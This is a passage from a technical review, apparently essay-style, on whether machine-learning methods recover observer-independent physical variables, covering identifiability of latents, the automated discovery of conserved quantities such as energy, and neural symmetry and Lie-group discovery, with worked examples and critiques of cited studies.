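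Labels work in a similar way. An observer might record which environment each measurement comes from, for example the day on which an apparatus was used. If the latents are independent within each environment and their distributions change enough between environments, the data determine each latent up to a function of that latent alone. In the simplest models this function is the square, so the sign is lost. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses labels that show which trajectories come from the same system. Lu and colleagues supplied much the same information by pairing two stretches of a recording with the same dynamics. The differences between environments are real, but the observer groups the data in these cases.

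Independence is a poor assumption when the latents influence each other. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, drop it for linear causal models and find that data from varied environments determine which latents influence which but leave some latents mixed with their causes. They show that this ambiguity is basically unavoidable in their setting. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) reaches the same degree of recovery when the observations are nonlinear functions of the latents.

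Interventions can separate a variable from its causes. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, consider experiments that cut one latent variable off from everything that normally influences it. Two different experiments of this kind on each latent determine all the latents up to their order and a rescaling of each, even if the learner isn't told which latent each experiment changed. The learner does have to know how many latents there are. More interventions cannot remove the freedom to rescale. The system's response to an intervention is a fact about the world, but the available interventions depend on the observer's body and tools, and an alien's might differ from ours.

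Sparsity, a preference for latents that influence each other as little as possible, comes closest to letting the physical system determine the coordinates. Take two separate 1-kilogram masses on springs with stiffnesses 4 and 9. Their accelerations are −4x₁ and −9x₂, so neither position affects the other. If we instead use the sum S = x₁ + x₂ and the difference D = x₁ − x₂, the acceleration of S is −6.5S + 2.5D, so D affects S. A penalty on such links therefore favours x₁ and x₂. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), describes a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues that if the true links are sparse and the latents' behaviour varies enough, the penalty recovers the latents up to order.

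However, sparse coordinates are not always the ones people would name first. If both springs have stiffness 4, the sum and difference of the positions also obey separate equations, so the penalty is the same for either pair of variables. If a third spring joins the two masses, the sum and difference still evolve separately but the positions do not, so the penalty is now lower for the sum and difference. Physicists do use these variables, which they call normal modes, but someone watching the apparatus sees two masses. The dynamics determine how the variables in each pair are linked, but the preference for fewer links is built into the learner.

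Two theorems from 2026 show that data can fix the underlying factors without labels, time or interventions. Simon and colleagues assume that each factor changes the observations in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and that every combination of factor values occurs. Together with one further technical condition, these assumptions fix the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. They tested this by training 720 models. Models with the right-angle constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while models without it fitted the data equally well but failed to recover them.

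They present the theorem as a challenge to the impossibility result, but the two are compatible, since the right-angle condition is the sort of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues called necessary. The condition also depends on the observer, because the angles are between changes in the measurements, and a different sensor can alter them. The requirement that all combinations occur depends on the situation. In Simon and colleagues' example of a ball on a rectangular field, it favours describing the ball's position by its distances along the two sides over using distance and direction from a point. By the same reasoning, a round field would favour distance and direction from the centre.

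In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) assumes instead that the latents fall into several Gaussian clusters and that the decoder, like many common networks, has a finite number of linear pieces. If no shift, rotation, stretch or shear maps the set of clusters onto itself, and the decoder's pieces meet some further conditions, then the data fix the latents up to one such transformation of the whole space. An asymmetric set of clusters thus lacks the symmetry that left the latents undetermined with a single round Gaussian. But a mixture such as x + v/2 still fits the data as well as x does, unless the variables are also independent within each cluster.

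Simplicity penalties depend heavily on the observer's notation. The shortest formula for a conserved quantity of the spring is arguably mv² + kx², which is twice the energy and is shorter to write because it omits the two factors of ½. A program with a different list of allowed functions might select a different formula.

### The number, the information and the coordinates again

All these changes of variables preserve the number of latents, as long as they are continuous. Without continuity, even that number is arbitrary, because one can store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits (0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751). Ordinary neural networks can't do this because they compute continuous functions, and it is hard to think of a useful physical measurement that would require it.

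The information is also unique, but only relative to what the learner observes. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore group together all past observations that lead to the same predictions about future ones. They show that this is the unique coarsest grouping that predicts as well as the full history. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume give the same macrostates as temperature and entropy. They treat the dynamics as objective but the choice of observables as subjective.

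Suppose one learner films the spring and another has a sensor that measures only the mass's distance from the centre. The second learner cannot distinguish a mass moving outwards on the left from one moving outwards on the right at the same distance and speed. Both learners need two variables, but only the first learner's variables need to distinguish left from right. Both can still work out the energy, because it does not depend on which side the mass is on.

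Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps explain why some variables carry over from one observer to another better than others. They prove that their two conditions guarantee translation between agents and that nothing weaker would. The other agent might use any single observation as its latent variable. A variable that is certain to be a function of that latent must therefore be computable from each observation alone, as the temperature of a gas is.

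On these results alone, if learners' observations capture enough of the same system, the number of variables and the information in them can be observer-independent, but the coordinates cannot. Some geometry may be recoverable without the coordinates. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that distances, angles and volumes can be identifiable even when the latent variables themselves are not. But if two learners arrive at the same coordinates, they must share something besides the data, such as a preference for sparse links.

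Training runs may agree only because they share a design. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement between runs from agreement with the true factors in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They prove that if a model's outputs are identifiable, limiting how far its decoder can stretch or squeeze distances makes the latents of different runs nearly match, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. This agreement requires few assumptions about how the world produced the data, but the shared coordinates need not be the true ones.

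## Learning conserved quantities from trajectories

Energy is a better candidate for an observer-independent variable than position or velocity. A program can search for it without built-in physics by looking for a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory. Physicists usually derive conserved quantities from the equations of motion or, through Noether's theorem, from symmetries. Several groups have tried to find them in recorded motion instead.

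### Counting the laws

The simplest approach counts conserved quantities without identifying them. Each conserved quantity reduces the dimension of the region of phase space that a trajectory can reach by one. The number of conserved quantities is therefore the number of state variables minus the dimension of the surface that the trajectory fills. Liu and Tegmark (2021) built a program around this subtraction in *AI Poincaré*.

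The program receives positions and velocities from one long simulated trajectory. It rescales the data to spread equally in all directions, and removes any direction with no spread, since that direction is already a conserved quantity. It then adds random noise to points on the trajectory and trains a network to undo the noise. For a spring, whose trajectory is an ellipse, the network does best by moving each noisy point to the nearest part of the ellipse. This removes the displacement across the curve but keeps the displacement along it. When the program adds and removes noise thousands of times from one starting point, the resulting points spread out along the ellipse and hardly at all away from it. The program then measures the spread in each direction, and counts a direction as a conservation law if its share of the total is less than a tenth of what it would be if all directions had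 equal spread. The noise has to be moderate, because errors in the data hide very small noise, while large noise blurs the shape of the trajectory.

| System | State variables | Dimension filled | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator (a spring) | 2 | 1 | 1: energy |
| Planet around a fixed sun | 4 | 1 | 3: energy, angular momentum, direction of the orbit's long axis |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3 | 1: energy |
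| Magnetic mirror (a charged particle held by a magnetic field) | 4 | 3 | 1: energy |
| Three bodies under gravity | 12 | 6 | 6: energy, angular momentum, position and velocity of the centre of mass (two components each) |

The program gave the right count for all five systems, from each of 100 random starting points. The oscillator is a weak test, because a single trajectory in a plane is a curve, so the count is always 2 − 1 = 1. The double pendulum and the three bodies are much harder tests.

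The subtraction works only if the trajectory visits every part of the surface open to it, and some trajectories don't. Liu and Tegmark found that a double pendulum released with both arms at about 65 degrees repeats its motion exactly, so its trajectory is a closed curve and the count rises from one to three. At small angles the count is two, because the motion separates into two independent vibrations, each of which conserves its own energy. Changing the force of gravity slightly, from 1/r² to 1/r²⁺ᵋ, makes a planet's orbit rotate slowly, so the direction of its long axis appears to be conserved for about 1/ε orbits. Two of the six quantities in the three-body problem also depend on how the researchers started the simulation, because the centre of mass stays in place only if it starts at rest.

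### Four laws or eleven

In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) started from the equations of motion instead of one trajectory. If f is the rate of change of the state, a function H is conserved exactly when ∇H · f = 0, meaning that the direction in which H grows fastest is everywhere at right angles to the motion. The program trains several networks at once to make the squared cosine of the angle between ∇H and f small. A penalty discourages the networks from learning the same function, and the program then counts how many independent functions they have learned.

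For three equal masses, the program found 11 conserved quantities when the networks could learn any function. It found four when the researchers required each function to be a sum of terms for single bodies and terms that depend only on the distance between two bodies: energy, angular momentum and the two components of momentum. They took this requirement from Landau's mechanics textbook, according to which physicists reserve the name "conservation law" for constants that are additive and respect the symmetries of space and time. The program thus reached the number physicists would give because of a prior the researchers had built in. With masses in the ratio 400:20:1, it found five, probably because the lighter bodies barely disturb the heaviest one, which makes some quantities nearly constant.

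The 11 has a general explanation, which is the starting point of *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026). Near any state at which a system is moving, a change of variables can straighten the trajectories into parallel lines. If the system has d state variables, d − 1 numbers identify which line it is on, and they stay constant as it moves along that line. Every system therefore has d − 1 conservation laws in a small enough region, even if it has none in the ordinary sense, so only the laws that extend to large regions are interesting.

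Two independent springs show what can go wrong with the extension. Each spring's energy is conserved everywhere, and near any state there is a third constant, which records how far one spring is ahead of the other in its cycle. If one spring vibrates exactly twice as fast as the other, the third constant also exists everywhere. Liu, the first author of *AI Poincaré 2.0*, had expected only two constants in this case, but the program correctly found three. This is better evidence than most rediscoveries, since the designers could not have built in an answer they didn't know. But if the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the third constant is discontinuous at every point, and networks fail to learn it because they tend towards smooth functions. Liu and colleagues count this failure as an advantage, because the slightest measurement error would make such a quantity useless for prediction.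 Any observer with imperfect instruments, human or not, would therefore have a reason to ignore it.

Other choices are more arbitrary. When the two springs have the same frequency, there are four simple conserved quantities, but only three are independent. The program's formula search returned xy + pₓp_y and left out the familiar angular momentum, xp_y − ypₓ, because it tries plus signs before minus signs.

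### Nearly conserved quantities and chaos

Adriazola and colleagues train networks on a small box of states, then on progressively larger ones, to see which local conservation laws extend. In each box, the first network learns a conserved function. For each further network, they divide the loss by a measure of how independent its function is of the earlier ones, which heavily penalises repeats. The number of networks that reach a low loss is the number of conservation laws in that box.

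They tried this on the Hénon-Heiles system, a simplified model of a star moving in a galaxy, which has four state variables and an adjustable parameter ε. At ε = −1/3 the system has two conserved quantities. Above this value only energy is conserved, and the motion can be chaotic. In small boxes the method found three conservation laws, as the theorem requires, and the third broke down when the box reached a state where the system is at rest. The second law kept a low loss in every box tested at ε = −0.3 and ε = −0.2, although no such law exists, and clearly failed only from ε = −0.1 upwards. When they used regions bounded by energy instead of boxes, the failure first became visible at ε = −0.25.

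Adriazola and colleagues explain the false law by calculating how far the second constant, which is exact at ε = −1/3, is from being conserved at other values of ε. The loss grows roughly as (ε + 1/3)², so it is about 100 times smaller at −0.3 than at 0. A loss that small is hard to distinguish from the network's training error. For the double pendulum, the number of conserved quantities found fell from three to two to one as the boxes grew, with no sharp threshold for the drop from two to one.

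These counts depend on which motions an observer sees and how precisely the observer measures them. An observer who saw only small swings of a double pendulum, or whose instruments were too coarse to detect a slow drift, would have good reason to believe in a second conserved quantity besides energy. Only energy is conserved at all amplitudes and at any precision.

### Learning the function

To compute the value of a conserved quantity for a particular state, rather than only count the conserved quantities, researchers train a network that takes in the state and outputs one number. The loss penalises changes in that number along a trajectory. A network that outputs the same number for every state would incur no penalty, so the loss needs another term that makes the output differ between trajectories.

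There are several ways to make the comparison. According to Adriazola and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Wetzel and others used siamese networks, in which two copies of the same network process a pair of related observations. If the copies have to give matching outputs for observations from the same trajectory and different outputs otherwise, they must compute something that stays constant along each trajectory. A method by Peter Lu and others uses optimal transport, which defines the distance between two clouds of points as the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other. Trajectories with the same conserved values fill the same surface, so the distance between their clouds is small, and a map of these distances shows the number of conserved quantities and their values. This method needs neither a model of the motion nor accurate time measurements.

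All these methods assume that a function which is constant along trajectories and different between them will be the one that physicists use. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, tested this in a course project at Yale University, on a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Their loss is

average of [f(next state) − f(present state)]² + a penalty if the variance of f between trajectories is too low.

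Some runs also used energy labels, in a third term that compared f with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, ignoring differences of scale and offset. R² here is the squared correlation between the network's output and the true energy on unseen trajectories.

| Model | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network, energy labels | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Unrestricted network, no labels | 0.711 | 0.00056 | 0.0002 |
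| Function of velocity plus function of position, labels | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Weighted sum of listed terms, labels, short training | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.956 |
| Weighted sum of listed terms, labels, long training | 0.996 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

The results with labels are no evidence that energy is observer-independent, since the researchers told the network what the energy was. The second row does test this, and there the match disappeared on two of the three systems. With 1 per cent noise in the data, the unrestricted network with labels did slightly better than the velocity-plus-position model on the projectile and the spring, and slightly worse on the pendulum. Every figure comes from a single training run.

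Bukowski and colleagues conclude that the network can learn conserved quantities but needs labels to identify which one is the energy. This is plausible for the projectile, which conserves its horizontal velocity vₓ, the vertical part of its energy ½v_y² + gy, and the combination x + vₓv_y/g, as well as its total energy. A network that had learned one of these other quantities, or a mixture, could easily have an R² of 0.711.

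The explanation doesn't work for the pendulum and the spring. Each has two state variables, and in these experiments the pendulum never goes over the top, so all the states with a given energy lie on one closed curve. Any function that is constant along every trajectory must therefore be a function of the energy, which leaves no other independent conserved quantity for the labels to rule out. If that function always rises with energy, R² should be high. For energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of the energy has an R² of 0.94 with the energy itself, and the square root has 0.96. If R² is near zero, either the network learned a function that falls and then rises with energy, such as the squared distance from the average energy, or it did not learn a conserved quantity.

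The second possibility is quite likely because the loss compares only neighbouring states, 0.005 seconds apart, while each recording lasts one second, about half a cycle. If the network simply output the position of the mass, scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared change per step with this spring would be about 10 × 0.005², or 0.00025. That is almost as good as the perfect score of 0, although the position can go from one extreme to the other during the recording. Position is also uncorrelated with energy, since the mass is on the left as often as on the right, which would explain R² values near zero. The projectile's height does correlate with energy, so this explanation is also compatible with the 0.711. Training may also have failed, as it did in the short pendulum run with a weighted sum of terms, which recovered the kinetic energy but not the potential energy.

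A plot of the network's output against energy would show whether the output is a function of energy, because the points would fall on a curve if it were and scatter if it weren't. For the runs without labels, Bukowski and colleagues report only R². Their experiment shows that this particular loss does not reliably lead to energy, but not that an unlabelled learner would converge on a different conserved quantity.

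The researchers also trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to predict the motion one step at a time. Its mean squared error was between 0.0003 and 0.006. But even though they corrected every step towards a learned energy, the energy along the model's trajectories varied much more than in the reference data, by a factor of 7,500 for the projectile, 23,000 for the spring and 36,000 for the pendulum.

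The ratios exaggerate the problem because true energy is constant and the reference data vary only through numerical error. A more precise reference simulation would make the ratios even larger. The pendulum's energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the range of energies in the data, about 14. A model can evidently predict a second of motion well without conserving energy exactly, but these figures don't suggest that it had learned nothing about energy.

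### False laws

A program that rewards constancy will sometimes report a conservation law that doesn't exist. This can happen when it searches for several laws at once. *AI Poincaré 2.0* trains several networks and penalizes them for learning similar functions. If the penalty is too strong, an extra network gets a lower loss by learning a function that is not conserved than by repeating one that is. Liu and colleagues calculate that with two networks and one real law, this happens once the penalty's weight exceeds about one half. They used 0.02.

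Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, tried to eliminate false laws with a series of checks. The loss divides the variance along each trajectory by the variance between trajectories, so a coordinate that merely changes slowly from step to step no longer scores well. Ray trains the network from ten random starts, keeps the best run, and then looks for a formula. The formula's standard deviation along a trajectory must be below 1 per cent of its average value. Because adding 1,000 to almost any quantity makes its relative variation tiny, the averages for different trajectories must also differ by at least ten times the typical variation within one. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, one formula varied by only 0.046 per cent but failed the second check because its averages differed by just 0.16 times the variation within a trajectory.

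Ray reports a correct discovery on all four systems with conservation laws and no false laws on five without, but both results have problems. The five include a frictionless double pendulum, which conserves energy, and the restricted three-body problem, which conserves the Jacobi integral, so the method missed a law in each. One of the four reported successes is a pair of masses joined by springs to each other and to two walls. Ray gives a logarithmic function of the summed momenta as an example of the best accepted law for this system. But the walls exert forces on the masses, so the sum of the momenta is not conserved, and no function of it can be unless that function is nearly constant everywhere. Ray also chose the allowed functions separately for each system, including logarithms for a predator-prey model whose known law contains them.

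Checking a law against a learned model instead of the data creates another risk, because the law may hold only for the model. Doshi (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers*, trains a network to imitate the equations of motion, then searches for formulas whose values stay constant as the learned model moves. Learning the model first smooths out noise. With 2 per cent noise, the method found the pendulum's energy in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for a standard formula search on the raw data. For a planet's energy, the rates were 70 and 15 per cent. But when the network had learned the pendulum badly, the search produced 0.8(p² + q²) + 0.3 sin q. This formula passed a strict test at 10,000 states of the learned model, yet its value drifted by 15 per cent on the pendulum's true trajectories.

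### Constants that have to predict

A false constant is harder to learn if the same numbers must also predict the motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) describes a network that learns constants and predicts motion together. Its encoder takes a position, a momentum and the time of the observation, and outputs latent variables. The decoder is the exact inverse of the encoder, and computes the position and momentum at any other time from the same latents. Training minimises only the prediction error, apart from a safeguard against badly conditioned latents that did not affect the main conclusions. Saltzis and Tefas prove that this error is zero on the training data exactly when every observation in a segment of a trajectory gives the same latents, so latents that drift within a segment cause prediction errors.

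The constants in this theorem are more general than energy. For a spring, the simplest solution is an encoder that runs the motion backwards and outputs the initial position and momentum. These are constant along a trajectory by definition, and every system, even a chaotic one, has as many of them as it has state variables. Calculating them from the current state also requires knowing the time, whereas energy depends on the state alone.

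As in Bertalan and colleagues' program, prediction determines the latents only up to a change of variables that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations, though here the change cannot involve time. Saltzis and Tefas call the choice of variables the frame. To test whether the latents stayed constant, regardless of the frame, they decoded each observation's latents back to time zero and compared the resulting initial states. They trained three networks on each of three systems: a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon-Heiles system. On unseen trajectories with energies like those in training, the initial states typically differed by 2 to 14 per cent of the distance the system had moved. At higher energies, the difference rose to between 20 and 31 per cent for the pendulum and the Hénon-Heiles system.

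They then fitted probes to test whether the latents at time zero contained the energy. A linear probe had an R² of about zero in all three systems. A quadratic probe reached 0.963 to 0.996 for the spring, a cubic probe 0.949 to 0.974 for the pendulum, and a degree-four probe 0.944 to 0.971 for Hénon-Heiles. A linear R² of zero does not mean that the energy is missing. A spring's energy is a sum of squares of position and velocity, so a linear probe would fail even on those variables. A linear probe was enough to recover the phase, the point in the cycle at which the motion started, with typical errors below 3 degrees.

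The latents contain the energy even before training, because the encoder is invertible and loses no information about the state. It is more interesting that such simple probes recover the energy, because the prediction error does not favour any frame, yet all three networks for each system ended up in a simple one. Saltzis and Tefas have not worked out which part of the design is responsible. The network had a good deal of help, since the designers supplied pairs of positions and momenta and built Hamiltonian structure into every layer.

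A further test depends more on what the network learned. The researchers gave the encoder the same state with a later observation time. The energy should then stay the same, and the starting phase should move back at the rate the system oscillates. Without refitting the probes, they recovered the energy with typical errors of 2.3 to 5.2 per cent. The phase moved at the right rate to within 0.2 per cent for the spring and about 1.3 per cent for the pendulum. Over the range of energies tested, a pendulum's swing slows by about 4 per cent as energy increases, but the recovered rates showed only 10 to 22 per cent of this slowdown. The shortfall could come from either the latents or the linear probe.

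## Learning symmetries and Lie groups from data

Physicists derive conserved quantities from symmetries, which are transformations that leave the laws of a system unchanged. Several groups have built programs that look for symmetries in data. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) traces this work to Rao and Ruderman, who in 1999 learned the transformations that relate one image to another.

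### Rotations, generators and commutators

The symmetries of an object form a *group* because doing one after another is also a symmetry, doing nothing counts as one, and each has an inverse that undoes it. A square has four rotational symmetries, while a circle has one for every angle. A group whose members vary smoothly with continuous parameters, such as an angle, is a *Lie group*.

A rotation of the plane by an angle θ moves the point (x, y) to

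(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

For a tiny angle ε, this is almost exactly (x − εy, y + εx), so the point moves by ε times (−y, x). The matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) turns (x, y) into (−y, x). J is the *symmetry generator* of the rotations, the infinitesimal transformation from which the whole family is built. Repeating tiny rotations many times gives a large one, and the *exponential map* expresses the result:

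exp(θJ) = 1 + θJ + (θJ)²/2 + (θJ)³/6 + …

Because J² = −1, the series adds up to cos θ + J sin θ, which is the rotation by θ.

Rotations of space have three generators, Lx, Ly and Lz, one for each axis, and the order of rotations matters. Suppose we turn a book by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) around the x axis and then by 0.1 around the y axis, then undo the x turn and then the y turn. The book ends up turned by roughly 0.01 radians around the z axis from where it started. The *commutator* [A, B] = AB − BA measures this effect, and for these generators [Lx, Ly] = Lz, [Ly, Lz] = Lx and [Lz, Lx] = Ly. All weighted sums of the generators form a *Lie algebra*, which is closed, meaning that the commutator of any two members is also a member. The *structure constants* are the weights needed to write the commutator of each pair of generators as a sum of generators.

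### Noether's theorem

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a system's Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity. For example, the Lagrangian of a mass tied by a spring to a fixed point on a frictionless table is ½m(vₓ² + v_y²) − ½k(x² + y²). It depends only on the mass's speed and its distance from the fixed point, so rotations leave it unchanged. The generator of rotations displaces the mass in the direction (−y, x). Multiplying each component of momentum by the matching component of this displacement and adding the results gives the conserved quantity xp_y − ypₓ, which is the angular momentum. Symmetry under shifts in space likewise gives momentum, and a Lagrangian that doesn't change with time gives energy.

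The theorem applies only under three conditions. The symmetry must be continuous, so a mirror reflection gives no conserved quantity. The motion must follow from a Lagrangian, which ordinary friction usually prevents. And the transformation must preserve the Lagrangian, or change it only by the time derivative of some function. Preserving the equation of motion is not enough. For example, if x(t) is a possible motion of a spring, so is 2x(t), which makes doubling a symmetry of the equation of motion. But doubling multiplies the Lagrangian by four, and the recipe above would give mvx, which is not constant. The two kinds of symmetry are therefore not equivalent, although Liu and Tegmark (2021) describe them that way in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*. So a program that finds a symmetry in data may not have found a conservation law.

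### Solving for the generator of a circle

In simple cases, finding a generator takes only school algebra. The following is a two-dimensional version of an example that Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, worked out for a sphere. Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1, and we want a matrix A, with rows (a, b) and (c, d), that moves points along the circle. The movement of each point must be at right angles to the radius, so

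x(ax + by) + y(cx + dy) = ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² = 0.

Each data point gives one equation in the four unknown entries of A. The point (1, 0) gives a = 0, and (0, 1) gives d = 0. The point (0.6, 0.8) then gives 0.48(b + c) = 0, so b = −c and A is a multiple of J. The data don't determine which multiple, because that depends only on the unit of angle. With only the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), b and c could take any values, and the solutions would include matrices that move other points off the circle.

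The same calculation works for the spring with stiffness 4 and mass 1, whose states lie on an ellipse of constant energy. The energy has slope 4x in the x direction and slope v in the v direction, so the condition is 4x(ax + bv) + v(cx + dv) = 0. The solution is a = d = 0 and c = −4b. With b = 1, the matrix turns (x, v) into (v, −4x), which is the spring's equation of motion, so the symmetry is the passage of time. If we plot v/2 instead of v, the ellipse becomes a circle and the generator becomes a multiple of J.

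These examples have only one generator because we assumed that symmetries act linearly and so considered only matrices. Infinitely many nonlinear transformations also keep points on the circle while moving them around it at different speeds in different places.

### Reading generators out of a network

Researchers seldom have a formula for the curve or surface on which their data lie. LieGG uses a trained network instead, because the slope of the network's output can be calculated at every data point. Each point of n measurements gives one equation in the n² entries of the unknown matrix. Real data rarely satisfy all the equations exactly, so Moskalev and colleagues use singular value decomposition to rank the candidate matrices by how badly they violate the equations, and keep those with violations close to zero.

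The first test of LieGG used a function of two five-dimensional vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. The network had no built-in symmetry, but LieGG extracted matrices from it that generate five-dimensional rotations. LieGG found accurate generators even when the training set was small, and more data made the network more nearly invariant to rotation.

The other test used randomly rotated images of handwritten digits. The researchers allowed only transformations given by a two-by-two matrix acting on the image plane, which left four unknowns. A six-layer network learned something close to a rotation, while a two-layer network mixed in some stretching and shearing. Neither network became fully invariant. Across networks of many shapes, errors in the learned generator correlated only weakly with classification accuracy (−0.31), and Moskalev and colleagues note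 that networks can learn different symmetries and still perform equally well.

### Learning how far a symmetry extends

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, set an easier problem. Their program, Augerino, receives labelled images and six ready-made generators: two shifts, a rotation, two stretches and a shear. It transforms the images at random, within a range θᵢ for each generator, and averages the network's predictions. Training adjusts the ranges together with the network to minimise

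prediction error − λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₆²).

The subtracted term rewards wide ranges, which training would otherwise not favor because a harmless transformation doesn't reduce the error.

For randomly rotated digits, Augerino learned to use all rotations. Another dataset showed one of two cartoon characters, either upright or upside down, with tilts of up to 45 degrees. The label depended on the character and whether it was upright, and Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees either way. When the label was the angle of rotation, it learned no invariance. The data determined the limits of these ranges, because the error rises once the transformations start to change the correct label. The designers supplied the idea of a rotation and had also rotated the images.

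Benton and colleagues found that λ mattered little, but the form of the reward can matter. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) describes a similar program, AugNet, which missed the correct angle when the researchers gave it Augerino's version of the reward. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out another limitation, which is that Augerino uses the same ranges for every input. A single range of rotations doesn't suit every digit, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 while an 8 stays an 8.

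### Transformations that leave the data looking the same

Other programs look for transformations that preserve the distribution of the data. They use adversarial training, in which one part of the program transforms real data and another, a neural network called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the transformed data from the originals. If even a well-trained discriminator does no better than chance, the transformation has preserved the distribution.

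In *SymmetryGAN*, Desai, Nachman and Thaler (2021) show that a transformation can preserve the distribution of a dataset without being a meaningful symmetry. If each height in a list of people's heights is replaced by the one at the opposite percentile, such as the 90th by the 10th, the distribution stays the same, but nobody would call this a symmetry of human height. The researchers therefore require a symmetry to preserve a reference distribution as well. They use one that is uniform over all of space, which means that the transformation must preserve volumes. They also restrict their search to linear maps combined with shifts.

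For a bell curve centred at 0.5, SymmetryGAN found the only two symmetries of this kind, leaving x unchanged and replacing it with 1 − x. When the researchers allowed only maps of the form 1 + cx, some runs got stuck at 1 + 0.5x, which is not a symmetry. Checking whether a discriminator still does better than guessing can catch this error.

They also tried the program on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, each of which produced two jets, or narrow sprays of particles. The data were the two jets' momenta in the plane at right angles to the beam. When the program was free to turn each jet by a different angle, it learned to turn both by the same angle, which is correct because conservation of momentum sends the jets off in nearly opposite directions. The researchers then allowed any rotation of the four momentum components. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is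 zero for identical distributions, to measure the change in the distribution of each jet's direction. It averaged 0.006 and 0.009 for the learned transformations, 0.37 and 0.34 for random rotations, and 0.001 for sampling noise alone, so the learned symmetries were good but not perfect. Each run gives just one transformation, so the researchers still have to work out the group.

LieGAN, introduced by Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023) in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, learns a symmetry group's generators, the matrices L₁, L₂, …, from data. It draws random weights w₁, w₂, …, calculates exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …), and applies the result to the data. Training adjusts the matrices to make the transformed data hard for a discriminator to distinguish from the original. Leaving the data unchanged would achieve this perfectly, so one penalty discourages transformations that change too little.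 Another discourages generators that resemble each other.

On simulated orbits of two equal masses, the learned generator had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the true rotation generator, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of Augerino that Yang and colleagues adapted to search all linear transformations reached 0.4880. SymmetryGAN returned a single rotation by 90 degrees, which looked like the correct generator because its matrix is also J.

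LieGAN scored 0.9998 when the researchers restricted it to transforming each body's position and momentum separately. When they let it mix the two bodies, it returned a different matrix. The masses were equal and the origin was at their centre of mass, so each body's position was always the negative of the other's. A program can therefore rotate the first body correctly by rotating the second body's position and reversing the sign. The two descriptions agree on every orbit in the data, but the mixed one fails if the masses are unequal, so it is partly a symmetry of the sample and not of the law of gravity.

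### The Lorentz group

Yang and colleagues also applied LieGAN to a much larger group. Each example in their data gave the energy and momentum of up to 200 particles in a jet, and was labeled by whether the jet came from a top quark or from lighter quarks. According to special relativity, the label should not change under the Lorentz group, which consists of rotations and *boosts*. A boost changes the viewpoint to that of an observer moving at a different velocity. The group has six generators, three for rotations and three for boosts, and the researchers let LieGAN learn up to seven.

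Six of the learned matrices were close to the three rotations and three boosts. The seventh rescaled the energy and all the momentum components by about the same factor. This rescaling is not in the Lorentz group, and it changes the mass of any massive particle. LieGAN thus found the six correct generators but did not establish that there are only six.

The researchers then used the learned generators to calculate a *metric*, the rule that combines energy and momentum into a quantity that all observers agree on. In relativity this rule is E² − pₓ² − p_y² − p_z², in units where the speed of light is 1. The calculated metric had a cosine similarity of −0.9975 with the correct one, and the minus sign is only a convention. The result is impressive because nobody had supplied the metric, although the researchers did supply energy and momentum as the inputs and required the symmetries to act on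 them linearly.

The agreement also has to be approximate, because repeated boosts raise energies without limit and no finite dataset can look the same after all of them. Yang and colleagues prove that LieGAN can reach a perfect match if the data are spread in the right way along the paths the group traces out, but they acknowledge that real data often aren't.

LieGAN can also report symmetries that the data lack. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) tested it on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction. LieGAN recovered the wrong range of rotations and reported a large range of horizontal shifts.

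### Requiring the algebra to close

Forestano, Matchev and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras*, use the definition of a Lie algebra as part of the loss. Their program receives points x and a function φ that gives each point a label. For each generator G, training reduces the average of

[φ(x + εGx) − φ(x)]² / ε²,

where ε is very small, so that the transformation leaves the labels unchanged. Further terms fix the size of the generators, make them orthogonal to one another, and penalise any commutator that is not a weighted sum of the generators. Training finds the structure constants at the same time.

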